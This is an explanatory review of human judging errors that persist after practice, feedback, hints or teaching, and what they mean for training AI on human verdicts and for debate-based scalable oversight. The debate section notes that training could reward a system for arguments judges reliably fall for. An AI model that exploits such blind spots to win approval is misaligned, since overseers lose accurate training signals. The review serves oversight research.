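# Errors in human judgement that survive training, and what they mean for overseeing AI

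## What would it mean for a judging error to survive training?

People make mistakes when they judge whether an argument holds or an answer is correct. Psychologists have catalogued many of these mistakes since the 1970s and have tried to remove them with practice, feedback and teaching. Some attempts worked well, and others left the error roughly unchanged. The remaining errors matter for artificial intelligence (AI) because developers train AI systems partly on human judgements. A system produces two replies, a person picks the one they think is better, and training makes replies like it more likely. If most people misjudge a certain kind of reply in the same way, training passes that misjudgement on to the system.

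A person who gives such verdicts, such as a juror, a referee of a paper or a rater of a chatbot, is a judge. To show that a judge has erred, an experimenter needs a ground truth, meaning a correct answer known independently of the judge. Logic exercises have one, but people often dispute the ground truth for moral and political questions, and some philosophers doubt that it exists. Even for these questions, an experimenter can sometimes show that something has gone wrong. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) describes an experiment in which the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with around 5,000 résumés, randomly assigned White-sounding or African American-sounding names, and found that the name changed the chance of a reply. Nobody knows which applicants deserved an interview, but most people would agree that the decision should not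 depend on the name.

### Random and systematic error

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise* (2021), illustrate the two basic kinds of error with teams at a shooting range. One team's shots scatter widely around the bull's-eye, while another's land consistently off target. Random error in judgement resembles the scatter. It varies from judge to judge or from one occasion to the next, so averaging reduces it. A systematic error is a mistake that most judges make in the same direction on the same kind of question, so averaging does not reduce it.

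The natural way to average answers to a yes-or-no question is a majority vote, and adding judges to the vote makes a systematic error worse. Suppose 101 judges vote independently and each is right with probability p. The majority is right when at least 51 of them are. The probability of this is the sum, for k from 51 to 101, of C(101, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(101 − k), where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of 101. The majority is right about 98% of the time if p is 60%, but only about 2% of the time if p is 40%. With 11 judges the figures are about 75% and 25%, so as the panel grows, its accuracy moves further from that of its members, up or down.

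The favourable half of this result is the jury theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that judges err independently and that each has the same better-than-even chance of being right. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, argue that real groups almost never satisfy both assumptions in the form the optimistic conclusion needs. Judges who never speak to one another still see the same evidence, share the same concepts and sit in the same hot room, and these common causes push their verdicts the same way. A statistician can restore independence by looking only at cases where the common causes are the same, such as trials where a lying witness seems sincere, but most judges are probably wrong in those trials.

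Suppose each judge has a 75% chance of being right on 80% of questions and a 30% chance on the other 20%. Across the whole set, a judge is right 66% of the time. Putting that average into Condorcet's formula gives a panel of 101 judges a more than 99.9% chance of being right. But the panel would get almost all of the first group right and almost all of the second group wrong, for an overall accuracy of about 80%, and adding a thousand more judges would not help. On the hard 20%, one judge picked at random would do much better than the panel. Dietrich and Spiekermann state the general result that, as a group grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the shared circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither side.

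So a panel can have a good overall score and still nearly always fail on one kind of question. The useful measure is the residual error rate for each kind of question, meaning the share of judgements still wrong after a stated kind and amount of training. Studies often report other measures. Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, pooled 160 effects from 41 studies and found that training reduced students' biases by about a quarter of a standard deviation (0.26). This figure measures improvement over untrained students, not how many answers the trained students still got wrong. A class that went from nearly always wrong to usually wrong could show the same gain.

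### Kinds of correction

Consider this argument: all mammals breathe air; whales breathe air; therefore whales are mammals. Every sentence in it is true, yet the conclusion does not follow from the other two. Put penguins in place of whales and the same reasoning makes penguins mammals. A teacher who wants to correct a judge who accepts the argument has several options, which run roughly from weak to strong:

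- Practice alone. The judge works through more arguments of this form and hears nothing about the results.
- Accuracy feedback. After each verdict the judge learns whether it was right or wrong, without learning why.
- A hint. The teacher suggests looking for animals that breathe air and are not mammals.
- An explanation. The teacher shows that "all mammals breathe air" leaves room for other air-breathers, so breathing air cannot settle whether something is a mammal.
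- A course. The judge spends weeks or months on explanations and marked exercises that cover many forms of argument.
- Years of professional work. The judge assesses real cases for a living.

Psychologists use the word debiasing for any intervention that aims to reduce a systematic error. Many of their experiments treat practice as the baseline. In *Decision Making Can Be Improved Through Observational Learning* (Yoon, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2020), the control group just took one set of tests, rested for five minutes and took another. The paper also describes an older scale by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, which moves from a warning that bias is possible to a description of its direction, then feedback, and finally extensive coaching. Fischhoff's scale puts feedback above a warning or a description of the bias, whereas the list above puts bare accuracy feedback below a hint. The two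 orders differ partly because feedback can be a single word or a page of comments, and neither order always holds.

The first item on the list is the least certain. Years of work give people a lot of practice, but in some jobs they rarely learn whether their judgements were right. Yoon and colleagues cite an experiment in which estate agents valued houses after seeing a listing price that the experimenters had manipulated. The price swayed the agents as much as it swayed undergraduates.

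### What a single study can support

An experiment on training supports a claim about how much error remained after a specific amount of a specific kind of training. Concluding that no training could remove the error requires much more evidence, and writers on bias have sometimes drawn that conclusion too quickly.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, gave people unusually heavy training in stating probabilities that match how often they are right. Their first experiment had 11 sessions of 200 assessments, with comprehensive feedback after each session. People improved a good deal, but nearly all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions showed the same pattern. Further sessions of this feedback therefore seem to have added little for these people, though a different method might have added more. The pattern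 also doesn't show how much error remained, because learning also stops when there is little left to correct. Both experiments tested transfer, meaning improvement on problems that differ from those used in training. In the first experiment, people improved modestly on several related tasks and not at all on two others.

A text from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence describes experiments in which psychologists briefed people on hindsight bias and urged them to compensate for it, without success. The text compares cognitive biases in general to optical illusions, which remain compelling to people who know about them. Later work makes that general comparison hard to defend. Morewedge and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, trained people once, with a video or with a computer game that gave personalised feedback and practice, and measured medium to large reductions in six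 biases that matter to intelligence analysts. The reductions lasted at least two months. Hindsight bias was not among the six, so the original finding may well hold for that bias and the kind of briefing the psychologists tested, but it doesn't support conclusions about all training or other biases.

### Where a blind spot can lie

How widely a result applies also depends on what the judge gets wrong. Irving and Askell say that people might judge well on some topics or types of reasoning and badly on others. How well people judge might also depend on the situation they work in.

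An error that lies in the topic recurs with that topic. A judge who knows no medicine may misjudge every question about malpractice, however simple the argument, and a prejudiced judge may go wrong whenever the disliked group comes up. An error in the form of the argument recurs across subjects. Accepting the whale argument would be an example if the judge also accepted arguments of the same form about taxes or football. An error in the situation appears or disappears when the experimenter keeps the question the same but changes the time limit, the wording or the chance to ask for clarification.

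Experimenters can tell these causes apart by changing one and holding the others fixed, although some errors need two together. For example, many people who accept the argument about whales would reject the same argument about penguins. This is belief bias, accepting an argument because its conclusion is believable, whether or not it follows. The error requires both a faulty form and a topic that makes the conclusion believable.

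Two informal debates that Irving and Askell describe show how easily someone could mistake a fault in the situation for a fault in the judge. In the first, two experts, one honest and one not, debated a question in theoretical computer science before a layperson who interacted with them very little. The layperson sided with the dishonest expert because of a misunderstanding of the question, which the honest expert never noticed and so never corrected. A course in logic would have been the wrong remedy for that error. In the second debate, on how fast quantum computers can solve a certain class of logic problem, the judge could ask questions throughout. That judge and several others who read the transcript all identified the honest expert. Two debates on different questions are very weak evidence that letting the judge ask questions helps.

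### Scalable oversight and debate

Human verdicts work as a training signal only when people can tell good work from bad. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in its *Cognitive Science* research agenda that a judge who only reads a computer program may have no idea whether it will run. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes the same point about research tasks that lack a clear test of success, where a person's approval does not show that the work is correct. The paper describes two ways forward: developers can train a system on easier tasks and rely on the good behaviour carrying over to the hard ones, or they can improve the training signal on the hard tasks themselves.

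The second way, called scalable oversight, covers methods that let people supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot judge unaided. These methods usually aim to turn a hard judgement into easier ones that people can make reliably. For instance, another AI system might help the judge check the work, or people might break a large question into small ones.

Debate is the scalable oversight method that relies most explicitly on a judge. Two AI systems take opposite sides of a question and argue in turn. A person then reads the transcript and picks the side that gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner, and nothing else in the scheme rewards truth. Debate therefore depends on the hypothesis that when both sides play as well as possible, the arguments a human judge finds most convincing lead to true and useful answers. Irving and Askell state this hypothesis explicitly.

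Their example is a choice of holiday. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The judge knows what a good holiday feels like but knows little about either place. The Alaska system objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The Bali system replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The Alaska system has no answer, so Bali wins. The exchange covers a tiny part of what could be said about the two places, but it is still informative if both debaters are skilled, because a skilled debater for Alaska would have raised a stronger objection if there were one. The judge can therefore reach a conclusion they could not have reached alone, as long as they can follow each step and check some of the facts.

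By the same reasoning, debate could go wrong if a judge reliably falls for a certain kind of bad argument, because training that rewards a system for winning would reward it for using such arguments. Irving and Askell suspect that debate works only with judges above some threshold of ability.

### The questions that Irving and Askell asked

Irving and Askell wrote their paper at OpenAI as an appeal to social scientists. OpenAI's announcement, *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), gave examples of the unreliable human judgement that worried the company. For instance, people's ratings of how wrong an action is can change when the question includes the word "morally". The paper sets out seven research questions, three of which bear directly on errors that outlast training.

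One question is whether people can learn to judge better. Irving and Askell ask which works best among practice, peer review, debiasing, formal training in laying out arguments, and tournaments. Political forecasting gave them some grounds for hope, because brief training in probability improved people's forecasts for a year or more. They also ask whether the ability to judge carries over from one domain to another. Knowledge of a subject often does not, but they think skill at weighing arguments might. A third question is which questions people answer well. Developers could then rephrase questions into forms people answer reliably or, where no such form exists, train systems to express uncertainty. The remaining four questions are how well untrained people judge, how to identify good judges, which restrictions on debaters would make judging easier, and whether teams judge better than individuals.

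The question about domains is the most pressing of the three, because developers want to use debate on questions they have no other way to answer. If they had the answers, they would train on them. But an experimenter can measure a judge's errors only where the answers are known. Irving and Askell therefore propose starting with questions whose answers the experimenter knows and the judge does not. They also propose using human debaters, since the AI systems of 2019 could not argue in ordinary language. Every residual error rate from such an experiment comes from questions with known answers, and its relevance to the questions that matter most depends on whether it carries over to them.

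AISI's Alignment Project, which funds work on making AI systems safe, still lists systematic human error as a research problem, although according to the project's page, applications are closed and a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely. AISI asks researchers to assume that the system knows more about the task than its human raters, and that someone could in theory establish the quality of its outputs even if the raters cannot see it. In a separate entry, AISI asks for tests of oversight methods with human participants where AI systems cannot yet play their part.

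AISI wants several remedies tested, including pooling the answers of several raters, giving more weight to confident raters, letting raters talk before they decide, and allowing them more time. Pooling on its own reduces random error but not systematic error. Weighting by confidence could help with systematic error too, but only if people who fall for a bad argument are less confident than those who see through it.

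## What do practice, feedback, hints and explanations do to one well-studied error?

Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people quickly and confidently say 10 cents. The correct answer is 5 cents.

The decision researcher Shane Frederick made this problem famous in 2005 by including it in his three-question Cognitive Reflection Test, which was meant to show whether people check an answer that comes easily. Researchers have since tried most of the milder corrections on it, from practice alone to a full explanation, so we can roughly compare how each one affects the same error.

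### The answer, and why 10 cents fails

If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1.00 and the two together cost 2x + 1.00. The total is 1.10, so 2x = 0.10 and x = 0.05. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05.

If the ball cost 10 cents and the bat cost $1.00 more, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. If the bat cost $1.00 instead, the total would be the correct $1.10, but the bat would cost only 90 cents more than the ball. Most people probably have this second pair of prices in mind. In *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, the cognitive scientist Nick Byrd describes an experiment suggesting that most people reach 10 cents by subtracting $1.00 from $1.10, treating "costs $1.00 more than the ball" as if it meant "costs $1.00".

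The error is unusually systematic. Meyer, Attali and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*, gave 4,407 people a version in which a drill and a hammer together cost $330 and the drill costs $300 more than the hammer. Only 26% gave the right price for the hammer, $15, while 67% said $30. About nine in ten wrong answers were therefore $30, and a panel that voted on the question would almost certainly choose that answer.

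### Practice and accuracy feedback

Practice alone does little to reduce the error. Raoelison and De Neys (2019), in *Do we de-bias ourselves?*, gave 62 people 50 versions of the problem in a session of up to an hour and never told them whether they were right. In one version, a building has 340 dogs and cats, with 300 more dogs than cats, and people had to work out the number of cats. The answer is 20, though 40 comes to mind. People answered each version twice, first within five seconds while holding a visual pattern in memory, then with no time limit.

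Thirty-eight of the 62 people (61%) were wrong almost throughout, even with unlimited time. Fourteen (23%) gave a correct considered answer to the first problem and mostly stayed correct. The other ten (16%) started wrong and worked it out, always before their 20th problem, with at least 30 still to go. Of the 48 people who started wrong, about one in five learned from practice. Some of those who started right may have already known the answer, since 17 participants said they had seen the original problem before and could also solve it.

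A much larger study, *The non-effects of repeated exposure to the Cognitive Reflection Test* (Meyer, Zhou and Frederick, 2018), followed people over months instead of an hour. It tracked 14,053 online workers who took the three-question test up to 25 times. Each further attempt added an average of 0.024 correct answers. People missed 90% of the problems they had missed the time before, and nearly all the improvement came from a minority who kept spending time on the questions. Solutions were easy to find online, so some of this small gain may have come from people who looked them up. Comparing workers who remembered the test with workers who didn't would have overestimated the value of practice, suggesting a gain of 0.829 answers, mainly because people who are good at such problems are also more likely to remember them.

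Accuracy feedback seems to add very little to the effect of repetition. Janssen, Raoelison and de Neys (2020), in *You're wrong!*, ran two studies in which people solved 15 versions of the problem, mixed with 15 easy ones, in three blocks. Half the participants learned during the middle block whether their answers were right. On average, the feedback had no significant effect beyond that of repetition. A small number of people improved consistently. They had already tended to slow down on the misleading versions before any feedback, and they spent longer thinking after learning that they had made a mistake. The studies may have missed a small average benefit, and they gave feedback in only one block.

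Feedback helps more when people can answer the same question again. In the 2024 study, participants took eight trick questions, including the one about the drill and hammer. They later saw which ones they had missed, along with their wrong answers, and could revise them. The average score rose from 2.7 to 3.9 out of eight, so people corrected a little under a quarter of their errors and still got about half the questions wrong. This task was also easier than the one Janssen and colleagues set, which used new numbers, because people could rule out their earlier answer without working out what was wrong with their method.

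### Warnings, hints and giving the answer away

Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick tested stronger prompts in *The formation and revision of intuitions* (2023), which covers 59 studies and more than 70,000 participants. The Sex, Drugs and Economics blog post *New results on the bat-and-ball problem* (2023) quotes the paper at length and gives the main figures.

Five of the studies, with 3,219 participants, tested warnings. With the simplest warning, "Be careful! Many people miss this problem", the share of correct answers rose from 13% to 23%. Across wordings and samples, the change ranged from a fall of 9 percentage points to a rise of 17.

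In eight experiments with 7,766 participants, Meyer and Frederick ruled out the usual answer by adding the line "HINT: 10 cents is not the answer". People who had the hint from the start did 17 to 23 points better than people who never saw it. People who answered first and then got the hint improved by 16 to 22 points. Many people still failed with the hint, and in some experiments most did.

These results count against an assumption Frederick made in 2005. *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making* (Sinayev and Peters, 2015) quotes him as writing that "catching [the] error is tantamount to solving the problem". In the hint experiments, the researchers pointed out the error, and people often still failed to solve the problem. Meyer and Frederick now divide the people who say 10 cents into the "careless", who correct themselves after the hint, and the "hopeless", who are "unable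 or unwilling to compute the correct response".

The researchers then supplied the answer. Marginal Revolution's *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless* (2023) reproduces the wording, which used amounts of $110 and $100 so that the ball costs $5. One group read: "Before responding, consider whether the answer could be $5." Only 31% of these 2,002 people got it right, though this was more than double the usual rate. Another group of 1,001 people read that the answer was $5 and that they should enter the number 5 in the blank, and 77% did so. Even a perfect score here would not show whether people could solve another version, because copying a number doesn't teach a method.

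### Explaining the mistake

*From bias to sound intuiting* (Boissin, Caparos and colleagues, 2021) tested an explanation instead. After the original problem, participants read that the correct answer was 5 cents and that many people wrongly think it is 10. The text then showed that a 10-cent ball means a $1.10 bat and a total of $1.20, whereas a 5-cent ball means a $1.05 bat and a total of $1.10. It contained no algebra or personal criticism and didn't mention the shortcut of halving the answer that first comes to mind.

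In a pre-test with 104 people, 21.2% solved the original problem. After the explanation, 68.3% solved a problem in which a banana and an apple cost $1.40 together and the banana costs $1.00 more than the apple. Everyone received the explanation, so the pre-test could not separate the effect of the explanation from that of a second attempt.

In the two main studies, control groups worked on the same problems as the trained groups but read no explanations. Trained participants read two explanations in the first study and three in the second, each after a different version of the problem. Everyone also attempted new versions before and after this stage. The table shows the share of correct answers when people had unlimited time.

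| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, explanations (39 people) | 13.8% | 48.2% |
| Study 1, control (45 people) | 17.2% | 26.6% |
| Study 2, explanations (47 people) | 15.3% | 62.5% |
| Study 2, control (43 people) | 6.4% | 12.1% |

Compared with the controls, the explanations raised accuracy by 25 percentage points in the first study and about 41 in the second, though trained people still got about 52% of the problems wrong in the first study and 37% in the second. The extra explanation may account for the difference between the studies, but they used different people, and the gains in considered answers did not differ significantly.

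To test whether people had only learned to halve their first answer, Boissin and colleagues used a problem in which a bat and two balls cost $2.60 and the bat costs $2 more than the two balls. One ball costs 15 cents, but someone who halves the tempting answer of 60 cents will say 30. Among trained people, correct answers rose from 14.8% to about 42%, compared with a rise from 6.4% to about 14% in the control group. Many people had therefore understood something about the problem's structure, though fewer than had learned to solve the standard version. Halving did become more common among people who failed to improve.

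The explanations gave no advantage on other trick questions or on simple arithmetic word problems. One of the trick questions asked what place you are in after passing the runner in second place (second). Another asked how long 40 carpenters need to make 40 chairs if four carpenters make four chairs in four hours (four hours).

Most of the gain on the original kind of problem lasted two months. Of the 47 people trained in the second study, 34 came back after that time. They had solved 12.3% of the problems before training and 66.4% just after it, and they now solved 51.5% before seeing any new explanation. Another round of explanations raised this to 75%. Nine of the 34 had kept answering incorrectly after the first round, and they solved about 41% of the problems after the second. Boissin and colleagues did not retest the control group, but practice has so little effect on this problem that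 it is unlikely to explain the 39-point gain that remained after two months.

A later replication among French speakers, *Adieu Bias*, found that training improved people's quick first answers about as much as it had in the second study. Accuracy rose from 37.8% to 82.8% with training and from 32.8% to 39.2% without it. These figures combine the bat-and-ball problem with two kinds of probability question, so they don't show how much training improved answers to the bat-and-ball problem alone.

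When trained people in the 2021 studies answered correctly, their first, hurried response was usually already correct. Boissin and colleagues conclude that training changed people's intuitions, but Meyer doubts that similar findings should be described this way. In *The perks of having second thoughts*, an article from CUHK Business School, where he works, he distinguishes having an intuition from quickly applying a method already learned. Either would help someone who has to judge many similar cases in a day.

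Accuracy feedback telling people that they were wrong had no clear effect on the next version of the problem, whereas explaining why they were wrong moved a third to a half of all answers from wrong to right. However, none of these experiments compared the two corrections on the same kind of participants, and the explanation also included the correct answer. People couldn't reuse that answer on the next problem, which had different numbers, but it did give them a worked example. A fair test would add a third group that was told the correct answer each time without an explanation.

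### Why do some people still get it wrong?

People who still fail after a correction may be unable to do the sum, inattentive, unwilling to make an effort, or suspicious of the experimenter.

Random clicking is the easiest of these to rule out. Raoelison and De Neys mixed in control problems that left out the words "more than", for example a building with 340 dogs and cats of which 300 are dogs. People solved 99% of the control problems when they had time to think, so they were taking in the numbers. But a person who skims past "more than" will get them right and the real problems wrong, so the high scores don't show whether people took in the relation between the numbers.

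Low effort certainly plays some part. The economist writing at Marginal Revolution wanted a version that paid for correct answers, since some people may have been joking, though he doubts that joking explains the results. When people were told to enter the number 5, 23% failed. Copying a digit takes no reasoning, so they probably skimmed, refused, joked or suspected a trick. As a rough estimate, if the same share of the people asked to consider $5 behaved that way, that would account for 23 points of their 69% failure rate and leave 46 points to explain. The failure is not confined to the web either, since Meyer and Frederick ran three of their eight hint experiments on paper or in a laboratory.

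None of these experiments measured distrust. Someone who expects psychologists to set traps might take "10 cents is not the answer" as another trap, and paying for correct answers wouldn't necessarily remove that suspicion. An explanation requires less trust because the reader can check that $1.10 and 10 cents make $1.20, which may be part of the reason it helps more than a hint.

The evidence is mixed on whether people make this error because they can't do the mathematics. In the 2024 study, scores after the second chance predicted basic numerical skill much better than scores before it, and predicted performance on trick questions without mathematics much worse. Weak mathematics therefore probably explains a good share of the errors that remain after a second attempt.

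Yet many people who fail can do the arithmetic involved. In an experiment that CUHK Business School describes, Meyer and Frederick told one group that a bat cost $100 and a ball $10 and asked whether the prices differed by $100. Hardly anyone said they did. Another group had to work out the prices from the problem, and most answered $100 and $10. Three-quarters of those who gave this answer then argued that the two prices differed by $100. Since hardly anyone in the first group made that mistake, poor subtraction can't be the main reason for it.

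The numbers in the question also matter. Meyer and Frederick found that as the price difference shrank, people slowed down and correct answers rose from 14% to 57%, even though the algebra was just as hard. If the total is $110 and the bat costs only $10 more than the ball, the usual shortcut gives a $100 ball and a $10 bat. People look again because that answer makes the ball cost more than the bat.

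*Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?* cites work by Hoover and Healy in which people also did better after first solving an equation of the same form. Boissin and colleagues argue, reasonably, that a few minutes of explanation could not have taught anyone algebra from nothing, so most of the people who improved must already have had the skill and failed to use it. It is therefore too strong to call everyone who fails after a hint "hopeless". Some probably lack the mathematics, but others may only need to see why 10 cents is wrong.

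## Which forms of argument do people keep misjudging after instruction?

Anyone who doubts their answer to the bat-and-ball problem can add up the two prices. An argument is harder to check, because you can't judge its reasoning by whether its conclusion is true. The argument about whales reaches a true conclusion through bad reasoning, and the reasoning in "All fish can fly; salmon are fish; therefore salmon can fly" is good even though salmon can't fly.

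Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises, the statements it starts from, are all true. The salmon argument is valid because salmon would have to fly if both premises were true. A single counterexample, meaning a possible situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false, is enough to show that an argument is invalid.

In *Can Reasoning Be Taught?*, the psychologist Richard Nisbett writes that the Western world believed for 2,500 years that people could learn abstract rules, such as those of logic, and apply them to everyday life. He traces the belief to Plato. Twentieth-century psychologists mostly rejected it, though on rather scant evidence, according to Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*. Later experiments have shown that some kinds of teaching help people judge some forms of argument.

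### Arguments from "if"

In the statement "If a car's battery is dead, the car won't start," the "if" part is the antecedent and the other part is the consequent. Four simple arguments each combine this statement with one further fact.

| Further fact | Conclusion | Name | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The battery is dead | The car won't start | Modus ponens | Yes |
| The car starts | The battery isn't dead | Modus tollens | Yes |
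| The car won't start | The battery is dead | Affirming the consequent | No |
| The battery isn't dead | The car will start | Denying the antecedent | No |

People can draw two invalid conclusions from the statement "If the battery is dead, the car won't start." One is that the battery must be dead because the car won't start (affirming the consequent). The other is that the car will start because the battery is good (denying the antecedent). A car with a good battery and an empty fuel tank is a counterexample to both. In laboratory tests, untrained adults accept each fallacy roughly half the time, although the rate varies widely with the wording and the subject.

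Accepting these conclusions is sometimes reasonable. A parent who tells a child "if you mow the lawn, I'll give you £10" usually also means that the child won't get the £10 without mowing. A listener who takes "if" to mean "if and only if" can correctly draw all four conclusions. An experimenter who counts the last two as errors has to make sure that people didn't take "if" that way.

An argument's subject matters partly because people find counterexamples more easily in topics they know. Case and Speer (2019) found that students struggled with abstract "if" statements but did better with statements about calculus, which some of them tested by generating examples. Braithwaite and Rafferty (2025), in *Knowledge of Examples Affects Conditional Reasoning with Mathematical Content*, propose that the ability to produce and classify such examples is central to how knowledge affects deduction. If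 they are right, a judge who rejects a fallacious argument about cars may still accept one of the same form about chemistry, because they don't know enough chemistry to think of another cause.

### The selection task

In the 1960s, the psychologist Peter Wason devised the best-known test of reasoning about "if" statements. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides are A, K, 4 and 7. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether the rule "If a card has an A on one side, it has a 4 on the other" is true?

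The answer is A and 7, because an A without a 4 on the back would break the rule, and so would a 7 with an A on the back. The 4 can't break the rule whatever is on its other side, and the rule doesn't apply to the K. Only about one person in ten chooses correctly. Most pick the A alone, or the A and the 4.

People do much better when the rule sets a condition for permission. Suppose an office requires a manager's approval for every taxi fare claimed. An auditor with four files marked "taxi", "bus", "approved" and "not approved" will readily open "taxi" and "not approved", which correspond to the A and the 7. In *Pragmatic Reasoning Schemas*, Cheng and Holyoak (1985) showed that bringing this kind of rule to mind improved performance even among people with no experience of the specific situation. They argue that people usually reason about realistic situations with rules tied to goals, such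 as getting permission, rather than with the formal rules of logic.

Cheng, Holyoak, Nisbett and Oliver (1986), in *Pragmatic versus syntactic approaches to training deductive reasoning*, gave selection tasks to students who took a one-semester logic course. The course did not significantly improve their performance, but shorter training in rules about permissions and obligations worked better. According to a grant abstract on Grantome, a site that lists research grants, teaching people these rules improved their reasoning both immediately and a week or two later, while teaching formal rules did not help even immediately.

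Examples seem to be important to successful training. *Debiasing Reasoning*, Crane's doctoral thesis (2015), reviews the debiasing literature and cites the 1986 work as evidence that people need training in both the logical principle and the specific task, since neither helps much alone. It also describes experiments by Moutier, Angeard and Houdé on a related error, the habit of picking whatever items a rule mentions. Lessons in logic had no effect on this error, but training people to resist the tempting response reduced it.

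The training in permissions and obligations probably applies less widely than a logic course was meant to. Judges often have to assess factual claims, such as the one about the battery, which fit the pattern of a permission less naturally. The selection task is also an odd measure of what a judge does, because people taking it choose evidence, while a judge of arguments has to decide whether a conclusion follows from evidence already given. A logic student could have improved at judging arguments and still chosen the wrong cards.

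### What students of logic and mathematics learn

Other researchers had criticised the task used in the earlier study of a logic course, so Attridge, Aberdein and Inglis, in *Does studying logic improve logical reasoning?* (2016), measured reasoning about abstract "if" statements in a more sophisticated way. Students who already had some experience of logic improved significantly during a formal logic course, but students with no experience didn't.

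Attridge and colleagues conclude that students can be taught to think logically, given enough exposure. That would explain why beginners did not improve after a single semester. But students who take a second logic course may also be keener on logic or better at it than beginners, so a second course might not help every beginner who did not improve in the first.

Other evidence is more favourable to logic courses. In *Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Graphical and Sentential Logic Teaching*, Stenning (1995) compared a traditional undergraduate course with one that used Hyperproof, a program in which students reason with diagrams. He reports significant transfer from the courses to a range of verbal reasoning problems, and recommends that teachers consider students' differing aptitudes when choosing a method. So we can't generalise to all logic teaching from the finding that one course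 didn't change performance on one task.

Some students improve without logic lessons. Lehman and colleagues tested graduate students and found that training in law, medicine and psychology, but not in chemistry, improved reasoning about "if" statements. Lawyers, doctors and psychologists spend much of their time on obligations and on causes that may or may not be present, so the result fits the idea that people learn the rules for such reasoning by using them.

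Inglis and Simpson (2008), in *Conditional inference and advanced mathematical study*, found that advanced mathematics students accepted fewer invalid arguments from "if" statements than well-educated arts students did, but did not accept significantly more of the valid ones. This comparison can't show that studying mathematics caused the difference, since people who reason carefully may be more likely to choose mathematics.

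*Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills* (Attridge and Inglis, 2013) gives better evidence about the cause because it followed students over time. It compared students who chose to continue with mathematics after it stopped being compulsory with students who chose English literature. The mathematics students' reasoning about "if" statements changed more, although nobody had taught them the logic of these statements.

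The change was towards what logicians call the defective conditional, a reading of "if" in which the statement is relevant only when its antecedent is true. A mechanic who reads the rule this way considers only cars with dead batteries and sets every other car aside. The mechanic then avoids both fallacies, because the rule doesn't cover a good battery or an unexplained breakdown. But modus tollens becomes hard to accept. When the car starts, the correct conclusion is that the battery isn't dead, and the mechanic has set those cars aside.

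Studying mathematics may therefore make people reject one kind of good argument along with the bad ones. A test containing only fallacies would show the improvement but miss the new error. When a judge has to choose between two sides, wrongly rejecting a valid argument can be as harmful as accepting an invalid one.

### Believable conclusions

The same concern runs through research on belief bias. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, studied it with syllogisms, arguments that draw a conclusion from two premises about how categories overlap. One of their valid arguments ran roughly as follows:

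- No cigarettes are cheap.
- Some addictive things are cheap.
- So some addictive things are not cigarettes.

The cheap addictive things can't be cigarettes, so the conclusion follows. An invalid argument had the same believable conclusion but swapped the categories in the premises:

- No addictive things are cheap.
- Some cigarettes are cheap.
- So some addictive things are not cigarettes.

These premises establish that some cigarettes are not addictive. Every addictive thing could still be a cigarette, which would make the conclusion false.

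In the first experiment, 24 undergraduates with no experience of such problems each judged four arguments, set in passages of about 80 words that read like articles on current affairs. They were told to assume that the passage was true, to answer "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily followed, and to take their time. When the conclusion was believable, they accepted 92% of the arguments, whether valid or invalid. When it was unbelievable, they accepted 46% of the valid arguments and 8% of the invalid ones.

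Belief caused errors in both directions in an experiment by Evans and colleagues. Students wrongly accepted 92% of the invalid arguments whose conclusions they believed and wrongly rejected 54% of the valid arguments whose conclusions they didn't believe. Overall, they were right 92% of the time when logic and belief agreed and 27% of the time when the two conflicted. These figures are rough because each student saw only one argument of each type, so a single student accounts for about four percentage points. Evans and colleagues found the same general pattern in two further experiments. They also recorded how people explained their answers, and those who worked from the premises to the conclusion still showed a very small belief bias.

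That last finding suggests teaching people to start from the premises, but researchers disagree about whether instruction achieves this. Crane describes experiments by Newstead and colleagues (1992) in which detailed instructions about logical necessity, and about the exact meaning of words such as "some", reduced belief bias but didn't eliminate it. Evans, Newstead and colleagues (1994) tried to extend that result in *Debiasing by instruction*, but in their first experiment belief bias persisted even though the instructions stressed that a conclusion must follow necessarily. Crane interprets the two papers as showing that only very detailed instructions helped.

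When such instructions reduce errors, people may have become more reluctant to accept arguments in general rather than better at judging them. Suppose a student accepts 90% of valid arguments and 70% of invalid ones. If half the arguments are valid, the student judges 60% of them correctly. After a lecture on logical necessity, the student accepts only 70% of the valid arguments and 41% of the invalid ones. The score rises to about 65%, yet the student may be no better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones.

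Psychologists check for this with signal detection theory, a model first developed for tasks such as spotting a faint signal in noise. In the model, each argument seems more or less strong to the student. Valid arguments seem stronger on average than invalid ones, but the two sets of impressions overlap, and the student accepts every argument that seems stronger than some threshold. If both sets follow bell curves of the same width, raising the threshold is enough to produce the whole change in the example.

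Heit and Rotello (2014) repeated the instruction experiment and analysed it this way. According to Crane, they found that the instructions moved the threshold but did not change people's ability to distinguish valid from invalid arguments. This is the strongest evidence against treating the earlier gains as better reasoning, but it relies on a disputed model. Crane reports that Klauer and Kellen have challenged the methods behind it. Crane also reports that Trippas and colleagues found that beliefs did affect people's ability to distinguish valid from invalid arguments, except where simple problems, a short time limit or lower cognitive ability made careful reasoning unlikely.

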